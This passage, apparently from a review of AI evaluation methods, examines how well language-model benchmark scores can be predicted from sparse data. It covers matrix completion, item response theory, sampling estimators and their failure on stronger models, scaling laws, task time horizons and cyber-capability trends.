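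The probe trial does not show that five well-chosen scores are better than the fifteen or so that a typical model kept in the main trial, because the probe trial's error is not comparable with the main trial's 4.63. In the probe trial, the other models kept all their scores, so BenchPress had a fuller table to learn from. The error calculation also included the probe scores, each with an error of zero. Probe scores make up at most 420 of the 2,604 scores, or 16%. If all 420 were present, the reported median would be about the 40th percentile of the errors on the scores that BenchPress had to predict.

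Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose as probes the benchmarks that worked best on this table, then measured the error on the same table. Some of those benchmarks' advantage will be luck that does not carry over to new models. It would be cleaner to choose the probes using older models and measure the error on newer ones. They present the 3.93 figure as a measure of how well the current table can be reconstructed, and advise anyone with a different table to choose the probes again.

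### New models

A developer with a new model has a table of scores that covers only earlier models. To imitate this, Zeng and Papailiopoulos took 27 models released between DeepSeek-R1, in January 2025, and GPT-5.1, in November 2025. For each one, they kept only the models released earlier, revealed one, five or ten of its scores at random, and predicted the rest. They chose the models before looking at any errors. The median error was 9.20 points with one score revealed, 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten.

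The last figure is far too favourable, because the revealed scores again count as predictions with zero error. Suppose a model has 30 known scores, ten of them revealed. Sorted by size, its 30 errors start with ten zeros, so the median falls between the fifth and sixth smallest errors on the 20 scores that were actually predicted. About three quarters of those predictions therefore miss by more than the reported median.

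The table below shows a rough correction for a model with 30 scores. The last column applies if the real errors follow a bell curve centered on zero.

| Scores revealed | Reported median error | Percentile of the real errors | Estimated median of the real errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.20 | 48th | 9.6 |
| 5 | 4.83 | 40th | 6.2 |
| 10 | 2.57 | 25th | 5.4 |

The correction is crude because the 27 models have between 21 and 79 scores each, and because BenchPress makes more large errors than a bell curve would imply, which would push the last estimate higher. But the results for individual models fit the same pattern. Grok 3 Beta has only 21 scores, so with ten revealed, ten of its 21 errors are zeros and the median is its smallest real error. Its reported error falls from 5.7 points with five scores to 0.5 with ten. The zeros matter much less for the three models with the most scores, and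 their errors fall much less, from 7.0 to 5.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 4.7 to 4.2 for GPT-5 and from 5.3 to 4.2 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Five to ten scores therefore seem to bring a typical prediction for a new model to within about 5 or 6 points. The first few scores provide most of the improvement, as the previous section's formula for equally correlated benchmarks suggests.

The trial also leaves out hidden scores for which BenchPress could not produce a prediction. These would include scores on any benchmark that no earlier model had been tested on, and developers are often most curious about the newest benchmarks.

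### Ordering the models

Many evaluators care less about the exact score than about which of two models is better. Zeng and Papailiopoulos used BenchPress to fill in the hidden scores on each benchmark, then compared pairs of models in which at least one had a hidden score. BenchPress correctly ordered 83.8% of untied pairs, 88.0% of pairs at least two points apart, and 92.1% of pairs at least five points apart.

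Guessing would give 50%, but many of these pairs are easy because the table includes models as weak as Llama 3.2 1B and as strong as GPT-5.5, which almost any benchmark separates. In a related trial, using GPQA Diamond as the only probe put 78.9% of pairs at least five points apart in the right order, and using five probes chosen for the purpose raised this to 86.3%.

Picking out the best models is harder, again because of range restriction. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos used the completed scores to list the top tenth of models on each benchmark, the list typically included 72.4% of the models that were actually in the top tenth.

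### When a prediction deserves trust

Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested what improves predictions, mostly by removing data and measuring how the errors changed. Predictions for a benchmark got worse when they removed three quarters of its known scores, or all other benchmarks that correlated with it at 0.85 or more. In a separate trial with 23 well-covered benchmarks, increasing the number of models with known scores on the target benchmark from five to twenty reduced the median error from 5.8 to 4.7 points. It also narrowed the range meant to contain the true score 80% of the time from 32 to 23 points.

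BenchPress also needs models similar to the new one in its table. Its predictions got worse when fewer of the target model's scores were known, and when every model whose scores correlated with the target's at 0.95 or more was removed. With three scores revealed, predictions for the newest third of the models were better when based on the middle third than on the oldest third. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, found the same weakness in methods that work with individual questions, which lose much of their accuracy on models stronger than those used to fit them.

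Removing all the other benchmarks in the same category, such as the other mathematics tests when predicting a mathematics score, made no detectable difference. This does not show that subject matter is irrelevant, because the target model still had its scores in every other category, and together these are a good measure of its overall strength. The trial did not test whether five coding benchmarks alone would predict science scores.

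Prediction errors were larger on benchmarks where models' scores varied more, partly because a predictor can hardly miss by much when all models score between 90 and 95. So a small error is not always a sign of useful information, as the new game in the invented example showed.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos added a reliability estimator to flag doubtful predictions in advance. It is a small neural network that predicts how large the error in a cell will be. It uses how much BenchPress and other good predictors disagree, along with information about the data around the cell: how many scores the model and benchmark have, how strongly they correlate with the most similar models and benchmarks, and how widely the benchmark's scores are spread.

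The estimator separates good predictions from bad ones. The median error was 1.83 points for the fifth of predictions it rated most reliable and 3.10 points for the three fifths it rated most reliable. However, some of the predictions rated reliable will be for benchmarks where models' scores hardly differ, and using the benchmark's average as the prediction would also work well there. The list of predictions rated unreliable may be more useful to an evaluator, because it shows which benchmarks are worth running.

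### Sixteen questions instead of five benchmarks

An evaluator can also run a few items from many benchmarks. Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, using a table with no missing results. They ran 65 models on 109,564 items from 163 tasks and recorded whether each answer was right. They used the same evaluation software throughout, so their table largely avoids the noise that differences in harness add to the BenchPress table.

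Their method rests on item response theory, which psychologists use to score exams whose questions differ in difficulty. Each model has a general ability g and a few narrower abilities θ. Each item has a difficulty δ, a set of weights k for the narrower abilities, and a discrimination α, which is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. The probability of a correct answer is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−z), where z = α·(g + θ·k − δ)

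Krumdick and colleagues estimated the item values from 55 models and kept them fixed for the other ten. After each answer from a new model, the program updates its estimate of that model's abilities. It then chooses the item expected to most reduce uncertainty about the target tasks.

After the new model had answered 16 items, the mean absolute error was below 7 points on 112 tasks that none of those items came from. After 128 items, it was below 6. This measure is stricter than the one used for BenchPress because it gives large errors their full weight and excludes scores the program had already seen. Part of the error is unavoidable because each task's true score came from only 128 items. For a model that gets 70% right, chance alone can shift such a score by about 3 points on average.

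Running the most informative items regardless of length took 141,000 tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) to reach an error of 7 points. The total fell to 22,000 when Krumdick and colleagues chose items by their expected information divided by their expected token count. Choosing the items with the lowest expected token counts worked much worse, because those items provide too little information about a model's abilities.

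However, the untested tasks were often similar to the tested ones. The 163 tasks come from only 27 datasets, and different subjects within one exam count as separate tasks. The researchers assigned tasks to the two groups at random, so a held-out mathematics topic could be closely related to one of the tasks that supplied the items. Most of the tasks are also short and have clear answers, and the main analysis excludes models built to reason at length. A small trial with one such model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 16 tasks found no significant loss of accuracy.

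Krumdick and colleagues also assigned the models at random, so a strong model in the test group would usually have had equally strong ones among the 55 used to fit the method. This is not true of a new model that is better than all its predecessors.

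## Estimating a benchmark from a few questions when the new model is stronger

The simplest way to shorten a benchmark is to run a random sample of its items and use the average score on them as the estimate. If a model would get 80% of a large benchmark right, its score on 100 random items has a standard error of

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04, or 4 points.

About two thirds of such samples would give a score between 76 and 84, and about one in twenty would be off by more than 8 points. Halving the standard error takes four times as many items, so an evaluator needs 400 items for a standard error of 2 points and 1,600 for 1 point.

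The sample average doesn't use earlier models' answers, so for a given true score it is just as reliable when the new model is far better than any earlier model or makes quite different mistakes. Other methods try to get a smaller error from the same number of items by learning from those answers. This works well for models similar to the earlier ones, but most of these methods become unreliable when the new model is stronger.

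### Learning which items to run

Some public leaderboards record which items each model got right. Suppose that in these records, every model got items 12, 40 and 77 either all right or all wrong. An evaluator could then run only item 12 and count its result three times. Anchor-point methods extend this idea to a whole benchmark. They group items that earlier models tended to get right or wrong together, run one item from each group, and weight its result by the group's size.

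*tinyBenchmarks* (Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues, 2024) used the answers of about 300 models to choose 100 of the roughly 14,000 items in MMLU. Its estimates of the full MMLU score for about 100 other models were off by less than 2 points on average, while a random sample of 100 items would typically be off by 3 to 4. *metabench* (Kipnis, Voudouris and colleagues, 2024) used records from more than 5,000 models on six benchmarks with 28,632 items in total. It kept less than 3% of the items and still reproduced the six scores with an average root-mean-square error of 1.24 points, a measure that gives large errors extra weight.

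Both projects used item response theory, the exam-scoring method that Krumdick and colleagues also used. In this method, a model's chance of answering an item correctly depends on the model's ability and on the item's difficulty and discrimination. If the discrimination is 1, a model has a 50% chance of answering correctly when its ability equals the item's difficulty, and a 73% chance when its ability is one unit higher.

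The program estimates every item's difficulty and discrimination from the earlier models' answers. After a new model answers its 100 items, the program finds the ability that best fits those answers and uses it to calculate the chance of success on each remaining item. The estimated score is the average of the real results and these calculated chances. The best version in *tinyBenchmarks* combines this estimate with the anchor-point estimate, and gives the anchor points more weight if item response theory predicted earlier models poorly.

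Maia Polo and colleagues also fitted their method on older models and tested it on the newest quarter of the models, where the average error on MMLU was still about 1.9 points. But those test models came out between 30 December and 18 January, and a model released in those three weeks could easily be weaker than one from the previous autumn. BenchPress's trial on newly released models has the same limitation, because those models did not have to be better than their predecessors. Maia Polo and colleagues warn that a rapid increase in capability could cause extrapolation errors, and they recommend periodically refitting the method on newer models.

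### Eleven methods with fifty items each

In *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, Zhang, Dorner and Hardt directly tested prediction when the new model is stronger. They compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, 18 for language and one for image classification, using records from 83 to 448 models per benchmark. Each method could use the earlier models' answers to every item, but only 50 answers from each new model.

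To test prediction for similar models, they treated a random three quarters of the models as the earlier ones and the rest as new. To test prediction for stronger models, they treated the weakest half as earlier and the best 30% as new. They repeated each trial 100 times and measured the average absolute error in points.

| Method | New models similar to earlier ones | New models stronger than earlier ones |
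|---|---|---|
| Average of a random sample | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Random sample with regression | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Best of 10,000 random samples, with regression | 2.7 | 12.8 |
| Anchor points | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| Item response theory with anchor points | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| Corrected estimator | 3.3 | 4.0 |

The second method in the table takes a random sample of 50 questions and uses regression on the earlier models' results to learn how much weight to give each answer when predicting the full score. For similar models, this simple baseline was more accurate than the more elaborate method from *tinyBenchmarks*. Searching through 10,000 random samples for the best one improved it only slightly, so most of the gain came from learning the weights rather than choosing the questions.

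For similar models, regression on 50 items was slightly more accurate on average than a plain random sample of 100. Zhang and colleagues report an average error of 2.9 points for the regression and 3.3 for the plain sample. These averages do not support their claim that, even for similar models, no method beats a plain random sample with twice as many items.

For stronger models, regression's error was about three times the plain average's. The version that searched through 10,000 samples was worse than the plain average on all 19 benchmarks. No earlier method consistently beat the plain average, although item response theory with anchor points came close to it. Increasing the sample from 50 to 200 items reduced regression's error only from 13.6 to 11.1 points, while the plain average's error fell from 4.6 to 2.0.

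### Why the learned pattern fails

Regression helps with similar models because it corrects for luck, but it makes predictions worse when a model really is better. Suppose the earlier models' true scores have a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 5. A random sample of 50 items has a standard error of about 6.9 points at a score of 40, so most of the variation in these models' sample scores is luck. The best prediction therefore moves only 5²/(5² + 6.9²), or about 0.34, of the way from 40 towards the sample score.

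For another model from the same group, this reduces the standard deviation of the error from 6.9 to 4.1 points. But if a new model has a true score of 60 and also scores 60 on the sample, the prediction is 40 + 0.34 × 20, or about 47, because the regression treats most of the model's advantage as luck.

In this simplified example, the problem would shrink quickly with more items. The real regressions improved much less because they also rely on which items earlier models tended to pass or fail together. Those models might have passed or failed items 12, 40 and 77 together only because all three involve a long multiplication that they often got wrong. A stronger model that multiplies reliably will pass or fail each item on its other steps, which may have nothing in common, so its result on one item may no longer help predict its results on the other two.

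The regression gives zero weight to items that no earlier model solved, because results on them don't vary among those models. If a new model solves several of these items, its predicted score does not rise, even though these answers are the clearest evidence that it is better. Item response theory has a related problem, because failures by every earlier model show that an item is hard for them but give little evidence of how much harder it is than the hardest item they solved.

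Almost all the methods also tended to have larger errors for new models that were less similar to the earlier ones. Zhang and colleagues measured similarity by checking how often the new and earlier models were right and wrong on the same items. Two models that each score 80% and make unrelated mistakes would agree on 68% of items, so only agreement beyond 68% counts as similarity. For the random sample with regression, the correlation between similarity and error was below −0.2 on 13 of the 19 benchmarks, so similarity explains only part of the error. For the plain average, error showed no clear relation to similarity.

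### Correcting a prediction with the sampled items

The last method in the table is one that Zhang and colleagues adapted from other areas of statistics, where its name is augmented inverse propensity weighting. It uses a predictor to guess the new model's result on every item, then corrects the average guess using the sampled items:

estimate = average prediction over all items + average of (actual − predicted) over the sampled items

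Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items and the new model answers 100 of them, chosen at random. A predictor based on earlier models' answers predicts that the new model will get 55% of the whole benchmark right and 52% of the sampled items. The model gets 70% of the sampled items right, 18 points more than predicted. Adding those 18 points to the prediction for the whole benchmark gives an estimate of 55 + (70 − 52) = 73%. This is 3 points above the model's score on the sample because the sampled items were predicted to be 3 points harder than the benchmark as a whole.

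The correction works because the sample is random. Averaged over all possible samples, the predictor's average error on the sampled items equals its average error on the whole benchmark, so adding that error to the average prediction gives the true score, even if the predictor is badly wrong. If the predictor makes the same guess for every item, the guess cancels out and leaves the plain sample average. This argument is exact only for a predictor fixed before the sample was drawn. Zhang and colleagues fit theirs to the sampled items, so their estimate can be biased, but it still converges on the true score as the sample grows.

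Also unlike the other regressions, their predictor learns how each new model's answers to the 50 items relate to the earlier models' answers to the same items. The new model's own results therefore determine which earlier models are useful for prediction.

A better predictor makes the estimate less variable. If ρ is the correlation between predicted and actual results across items, n is the number of sampled items and N is the size of the benchmark, the correction can remove up to this share of the plain average's variance:

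ρ² / (1 + n/N)

On a benchmark much larger than the sample, a correlation of 0.7 would reduce the typical error by up to 29%, and a correlation of 0.5 by up to 13%. Zhang and colleagues measured average reductions close to these figures, 30.4% for similar models and 12.6% for stronger ones. This may mean that earlier models' answers still help to predict a stronger model's answers, but much less well than they predict a similar model's.

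When the new models were stronger, the corrected estimator beat the plain average on 18 of the 19 benchmarks, but the benefit was small. With 50 items, it reduced the error by 12.6%, about as much as running 65 random items instead of 50 would. Running 100 random items gave an average error of 3.1 points, compared with 4.0 for the corrected estimator with 50. With 200 items, the corrected estimator's advantage over the plain average was only 2.3%. An evaluator who doesn't already have the earlier models' answers would do better to spend the money on running more items.

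### A second test on the same leaderboard

In *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026) proposed a new method for choosing items and also tested it on stronger models. The method selects items that are informative about the full score but do not duplicate one another, then uses a regression that can take pairs of answers into account as well as single ones.

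They ran a tenth of the items in seven benchmarks and used only 30 earlier models, sampled from either the weakest 70% or the weakest 50%. They always tested on the strongest 30%. Their data came from records that Zhang and colleagues had prepared, so another team checked the methods, but not on new data. The table gives root-mean-square errors in points.

| Method | Similar models | Best 30%, fitted on weakest 70% | Best 30%, fitted on weakest 50% |
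|---|---|---|---|
| Bowyer and colleagues' method | 1.9 | 8.6 | 11.4 |
| Item response theory with anchor points | 2.4 | 4.1 | 4.3 |
| Average of a random sample | 3.5 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Corrected estimator | 3.0 | 3.5 | 3.6 |

For stronger models, the random sample beat every method that learns from earlier models, including those this table omits, except the corrected estimator. The corrected estimator had the lowest error, but its 95% confidence interval overlapped the random sample's, so this test does not establish that it is better. The 18 wins on 19 benchmarks are stronger evidence. For similar models, the corrected estimator did worse than every other learning method except anchor points alone, whose error was 4.9.

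The column for the weakest 70% leaves no gap between the two groups, so some of the earlier models could be only slightly weaker than some of the new ones. The method that was most accurate for similar models still had an error of 8.6 points there. Records from models just below the frontier may therefore not be enough to make such a method safe to use at the frontier.

The new method also put stronger models in the wrong order more often. Its rank correlations imply that it misordered about 8% of pairs of similar models but 24% of pairs of stronger ones, compared with 12% of stronger pairs when using a random sample. A developer choosing between two promising models would therefore make about twice as many mistakes with the new method as by averaging a random sample.

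Estimates were much more accurate for models from a new developer than for stronger models. When Bowyer and colleagues held out a whole family of models, such as Meta's Llama or Alibaba's Qwen, their method's error was 1.9 points, the same as for similar models. The families may have made similar mistakes because their developers used similar training data, but this test did not examine the cause.

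The method of Bowyer and colleagues tends to choose items of medium difficulty for the earlier models, which best distinguish those models. A much stronger model might pass all of them, and its result would then be the same whether its true score was 80 or 95. Bowyer and colleagues advise against using the selected items on models much better or worse than those used to choose them.

Regression is still a good choice for comparing versions of a model during training, as long as they perform within the range of earlier models. An evaluator who doesn't know whether a new model is within that range can start with a random sample of questions and compute both the plain average and the regression estimate from the same answers. If the plain average is well above every earlier model's score, the regression estimate deserves little trust. An evaluator who ran only specially selected questions can't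 make this check, because the plain average on those questions doesn't represent the whole benchmark.

Both trials with stronger models used benchmarks that mark each answer right or wrong, and most of the models are now old, so the exact errors may be different for other kinds of benchmark or for current models. The argument for random sampling still applies, but it requires questions from the benchmark whose score the evaluator wants. An evaluator who has run five other benchmarks but no questions from the sixth has no observed errors on the sixth to use in correcting a prediction.

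## From question-answering tests to agent tasks

Evaluators would save the most money if they could predict performance on agent tasks from short questions, because agent tasks are expensive to run. But small errors add up over a long task, which is one reason to doubt that they can. Suppose a task has 100 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 37% of such tasks, while one that gets each step right 99.5% of the time finishes 61%. On a test of single steps, these models would score half a percentage point apart, which is less than the usual noise. Real agents can notice a mistake and go back, so the effect is often milder.

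### Observational scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's performance to the computation used to train it. A developer fits one by training a model in several sizes, then uses it to predict the performance of larger versions. This is expensive, and the formula applies only to one family of models, since other developers may get more ability from the same computation.

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, replaced training computation with a model's publicly available scores on standard benchmarks. They called these scaling laws observational because they used existing models instead of training their own. They collected the scores of 77 models from 21 families on eight benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming and similar skills, and reduced each model's scores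 to three principal components. The first component is roughly an average of all the benchmarks and accounted for nearly 80% of the variance. The second emphasises mathematics and code, and the third mainly reflects programming. Together, the three components accounted for about 97% of the variance.

They then fitted an S-shaped curve, called a sigmoid, from the three components to the target task:

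E = h / (1 + e^−z), where z = β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α

E is the model's error on the target task, from 0 to 1, and its score is 1 − E. S₁, S₂ and S₃ are the model's three components. The fit determines the weights β, the constant α, and h, the error of a model with no relevant ability. That error is below 1 if guessing earns some points. Like BenchPress, the curve never predicts an impossible score.

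Within each family, the first component rises almost linearly with the logarithm of training computation. Ruan and colleagues concluded that families differ mainly in how efficiently they turn computation into ability. One curve can therefore cover many families, including models whose developers don't disclose their training computation.

Ruan and colleagues first tried the method on tasks where performance seems to jump suddenly as models grow, such as unscrambling words. They fitted the curve to 47 models trained with no more computation than Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta, and used it to predict the scores of 30 larger ones. These predictions were much closer than those based on training computation. They also published their formulas in advance and later checked them on 20 newer models, again with good results. None of these models had instruction tuning, so this check did not test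 the method's predictions about agents.

### Predicting GPT-4 from weaker agents

For agent tasks, Ruan and colleagues used AgentBench and AgentBoard, two benchmarks that require many rounds of action. They held out the best tenth of the models on each (GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench, GPT-4 on AgentBoard) and fitted the curve to the rest, which scored much lower. The predictions for the held-out models were accurate on both.

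This is encouraging, but it rests on only 27 instruction-tuned models for the two benchmarks together. Without GPT-4 and Claude 2, the only OpenAI and Anthropic models left are GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 1.3 and Claude Instant. Most of the others are open models such as Llama 2 and Vicuna, and the weakest, Dolly, solved no problems in HumanEval, a programming benchmark. The formula has five adjustable numbers, so a handful of capable agents largely determined the upper part of the curve. When Ruan and colleagues held out a fifth of the models on AgentBench instead of a tenth, the predictions followed the trend but were somewhat too low.

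They also converted the fitted weights back into weights on the original benchmarks. HumanEval had a large weight for both AgentBench (2.63) and AgentBoard (3.36), which they interpreted as a sign that agents depend on programming skill. The other weights are less consistent. MMLU had a weight of 2.34 for AgentBench and −0.10 for AgentBoard, while GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, had weights of −0.42 and 2.28. The two collections may require different skills, but when benchmarks correlate strongly and there are few models, weight can also shift from one benchmark to another with little effect on the predictions.

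Even the large weight on programming reflects only a correlation across models, so training a model on more code might not by itself make it a better agent.

### A different measure of underlying ability

In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford master's thesis, Kearns (2025) argues that principal components are a poor choice for predicting performance on new tasks. They capture as much of the variance in the observed scores as possible, including chance variation and the quirks of particular benchmarks, such as wrong answer keys. A new benchmark won't have the same quirks. Kearns also argues that the first component is largely a proxy for model size.

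Factor analysis accounts for measurement error, but the versions used on language models left out model size, so their general factor can also become a proxy for size. Kearns's alternative, the structured capabilities model, combines the two approaches. In it, size influences a few underlying capabilities, which determine the benchmark scores, with some error in each.

Kearns fitted both kinds of model to a large sample of public leaderboard results and used them to predict performance on held-out subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of difficult tasks from BIG-bench. The structured capabilities gave more accurate predictions than the principal components did. Separating size from ability should help most when a new task depends on something other than size. The subtasks are questions with short answers, so the result may not hold for agents.

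### Forecasts with dates

Observational scaling laws require a new model's scores on standard benchmarks, so researchers cannot use them before the model exists. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) wanted to predict how well the best agents would perform at a future date.

Their method first fits a straight line to the Elo ratings of the best models by release date. These ratings come from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose the better of two models' answers. The method then fits a sigmoid from Elo rating to benchmark score. It therefore uses people's preferences in ordinary chat to predict how well a model will do as an agent.

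Pimpale and colleagues tested the method on 38 existing models by repeatedly fitting it to older models and predicting the scores of newer ones. The root-mean-square error for the best models was 9.5 points, compared with 12.5 when predicting scores directly from release date and 8.2 when using the first principal component instead of Elo. They still chose Elo for the real forecasts because nearly every leading model has an Elo rating. But the benchmarks in this trial tested question answering and instruction following, and some test periods lasted only two months, so the trial could not measure how well the method predicts agent performance or scores a year ahead.

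To test agents, Pimpale and colleagues ran 17 models on SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, using a simple harness with a command line, a Python shell and a file editor. For RE-Bench, which tests AI research engineering, they used existing results. Elicitation made a large difference. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with their harness, but 62.2% with the best public harness. A model's chat rating doesn't depend on the harness, so it can't predict both scores. They therefore made separate forecasts for simple agents and the best public agents.

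| Benchmark | January 2026, simple agents | January 2026, best public agents | Strong performance expected (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | March 2026 (October 2025 to September 2027) |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | December 2026 (April 2026 to April 2029) |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | No forecast | December 2026 (August 2025 to May 2033) |

Strong performance means that the best public agents score 90% on the first two benchmarks. On RE-Bench, it means a score of 1, the level of human experts. The RE-Bench interval is nearly eight years wide, so hardly any outcome would contradict it.

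Amin's comparison of coding and science scores, described earlier, provides a rough check on the SWE-bench Verified forecast. The best of the models he compared, which were released up to March 2026, scored about 81%. The forecast of 87% for January was therefore about 6 points too high, unless a model outside his sample did better. This error is smaller than the typical error in the trial on older models. Pimpale and colleagues had expected their forecast to be too low, because their method left out the gains from letting models reason for longer.

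Flaws since found in SWE-bench Verified make the size of the forecast's error hard to interpret. The sigmoid has a maximum of 100%, which is correct only if a perfect agent would get that score. If some of the benchmark's tests reject correct repairs, the real maximum is lower, and a forecast near the top will be too high even if it predicts ability well. Contamination inflates scores, which tends to make forecasts too low.

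### How long a task a model can complete

Benchmark scores are a poor way to compare domains, because one benchmark's tasks may take a person a minute and another's may take a day. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), from the research non-profit METR, uses human working time as a common scale. METR defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task that the model completes on its own with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes human professionals.

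To estimate the horizon, METR fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. Apart from an adjustment for guessing, the curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β·log₂(h/t)))

where t is the human time for the task, h is the model's horizon and β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. On METR's own software and research tasks, β averages about 0.6. A model with a horizon of 60 minutes would then complete 50% of one-hour tasks, 65% of half-hour tasks and 35% of two-hour tasks. It would reach 80% only on tasks of about 12 minutes, so the required reliability has a large effect on the horizon.

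METR applied the curve to existing benchmarks with public scores and some estimate of how long the tasks take humans. Where only an overall score was available, it assumed the usual β of 0.6. On METR's own tasks, this shortcut gave horizons within a factor of two of those from the full method, but METR warns that the errors can be larger elsewhere.

In early 2025, the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more on science questions, mathematics contests and coding. Their horizons for operating a computer through its screen or a web browser were about two minutes, 40 to 100 times shorter. Epoch AI reports similar results on OSWorld, one of the computer-use benchmarks. People completed about 73% of its tasks, with a median time of about 112 seconds, while the best systems at the time completed a little over 40%. Epoch AI also notes that AI systems can quickly find information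 in texts that most people would need days to read.

A single missing skill can cause such a gap. OSWorld reports that inaccurate mouse clicks caused 75% of the failures it examined. Misclicks may not explain the short horizons on WebArena, another computer-use benchmark, because agents there can work from a page's underlying structure instead of its image.

The growth rates agreed better than the horizons, though not in every domain. Horizons for science, mathematics and coding doubled every two to six months, and the horizon for computer use grew at a similar rate but was about two years behind. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving system, which METR measured by a different method, doubled about every 20 months. At that rate, a horizon grows by about half in a year, whereas one that doubles every three months, roughly the rate METR found for one set of mathematics problems, grows sixteenfold.

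In some domains, a time horizon isn't meaningful. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% of questions about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending this weak trend would give a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes of video, but answering a question about a long video does not necessarily take many steps. Price was no better as a measure of difficulty on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, where OpenAI's o1 did about as well on expensive jobs as on cheap ones.

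METR also warns that its comparison covers only a few domains, mostly ones where AI does well, and that benchmark tasks are probably easier than real work in the same field. On a later page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR still expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks. It adds that an eight-hour horizon is closer to what a new employee could do in eight hours than to what someone who knows the job could do.

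### A trend in cybersecurity

Extending a trend to stronger models is risky even when growth rates agree. After revising its tasks, METR (2026) found the same long-run doubling time for software tasks as before, 196 days. But the revised trend used the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so the two results agreed partly because they shared data.

*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), tracks a separate trend in cybersecurity. The tasks require a model to find and exploit weaknesses in self-contained systems. AISI uses a stricter horizon, based on 80% success, and limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens so that models remain comparable over time. Under these conditions, AISI estimated a horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

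In November 2025, AISI estimated that the cyber horizon doubled every 8 months. In February 2026, it revised this to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, which raises the implied yearly growth from 2.8-fold to 5.9-fold. The new estimate was close to the 4.2-month doubling time that AISI calculated from METR's software results, but cybersecurity and software engineering are related skills, so this is a fairly easy test of agreement between domains.

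Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did much better than either trend implied. AISI had checked whether its February estimate depended on any one model by leaving out each in turn, which gave doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This narrow range shows that no single earlier model determined the trend, but it could not show whether the next models would follow it. AISI did not present the curve as a forecast.

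It is also unclear how far the two models exceeded the trend. The longest task takes human experts about 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 completed five of them on every attempt. AISI can't tell where the models' success begins to fall because it lacks tasks that they fail, and it could calculate a horizon for them only with the token limit. In May 2026, AISI left open whether the two models were an exception or the start of a faster trend.

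Results on longer exercises support the view that the gains were real. AISI also tests whether models can carry out an entire attack on simulated, undefended company networks. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in three of ten. The newer Mythos Preview was also the first model to solve a second network, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

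### Predicting the order and predicting the level

Differences between domains matter much less for ranking models than for predicting their scores. Suppose models A and B have horizons of 50 and 100 minutes on software tasks, and horizons 50 times shorter, 1 and 2 minutes, on computer-use tasks. An evaluator knows only the software horizons and wants to predict success on computer-use tasks that take a person 10 minutes. If β is 0.6 in both domains, the results would be as follows.

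| Model | Predicted from software horizon | Actual success on computer tasks |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 12% |
| B | 88% | 20% |

The evaluator correctly predicts that B is 8 points better, but both predicted scores are 68 points too high. A correlation across models would not reveal this error, because adding the same amount to every score does not change the correlation.

An evaluator could find the factor of 50 by running just one of the models on a sample of computer tasks, and could then predict the other model's score well. This correction works only while both domains improve at the same rate. If software horizons double every four months and self-driving horizons every 20, the ratio between them grows about fivefold in a year, so last year's correction would give predictions for self-driving far too high.

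Ruan and colleagues could predict GPT-4's actual agent scores because weaker models had already taken the same agent benchmarks. They used those results to estimate the constant α, which they could not have estimated from question-answering scores alone. If no model has taken an agent benchmark, an evaluator can guess from general ability which models will do best, but has to run at least a few of them to find out whether typical scores are near 10% or 80%. The evaluator also has to use the same harness for later models.

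## Predicting unseen tasks from what they demand

The prediction methods described so far need results from the target benchmark, either from earlier models or from the new model on a few of its items. No such results exist for a task that nobody has run. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) introduced ADeLe (annotated demand levels), a method that needs only the text of the new task and the model's record on other tasks. ADeLe rates how much each item demands of various abilities, then estimates the model's chance of success from how it did on items with similar ratings. *Nature* published a revised version under the same title (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026).

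### Rating an item's demands

ADeLe uses 18 rubrics, which are scoring guides with examples for each level. Eleven cover cognitive abilities, such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and working out what other people believe. Five cover knowledge of the natural, social, applied and formal sciences and of everyday life. The other two, atypicality and volume, cover features that can make an item harder without requiring more of any ability. Atypicality is how uncommon a task is, or how unlikely the item is to have appeared on the internet or in textbooks and tests. Volume depends on how long a competent person would need to complete the item. For example, getting ten easy additions all right is harder than getting one right, although each takes the same arithmetic.

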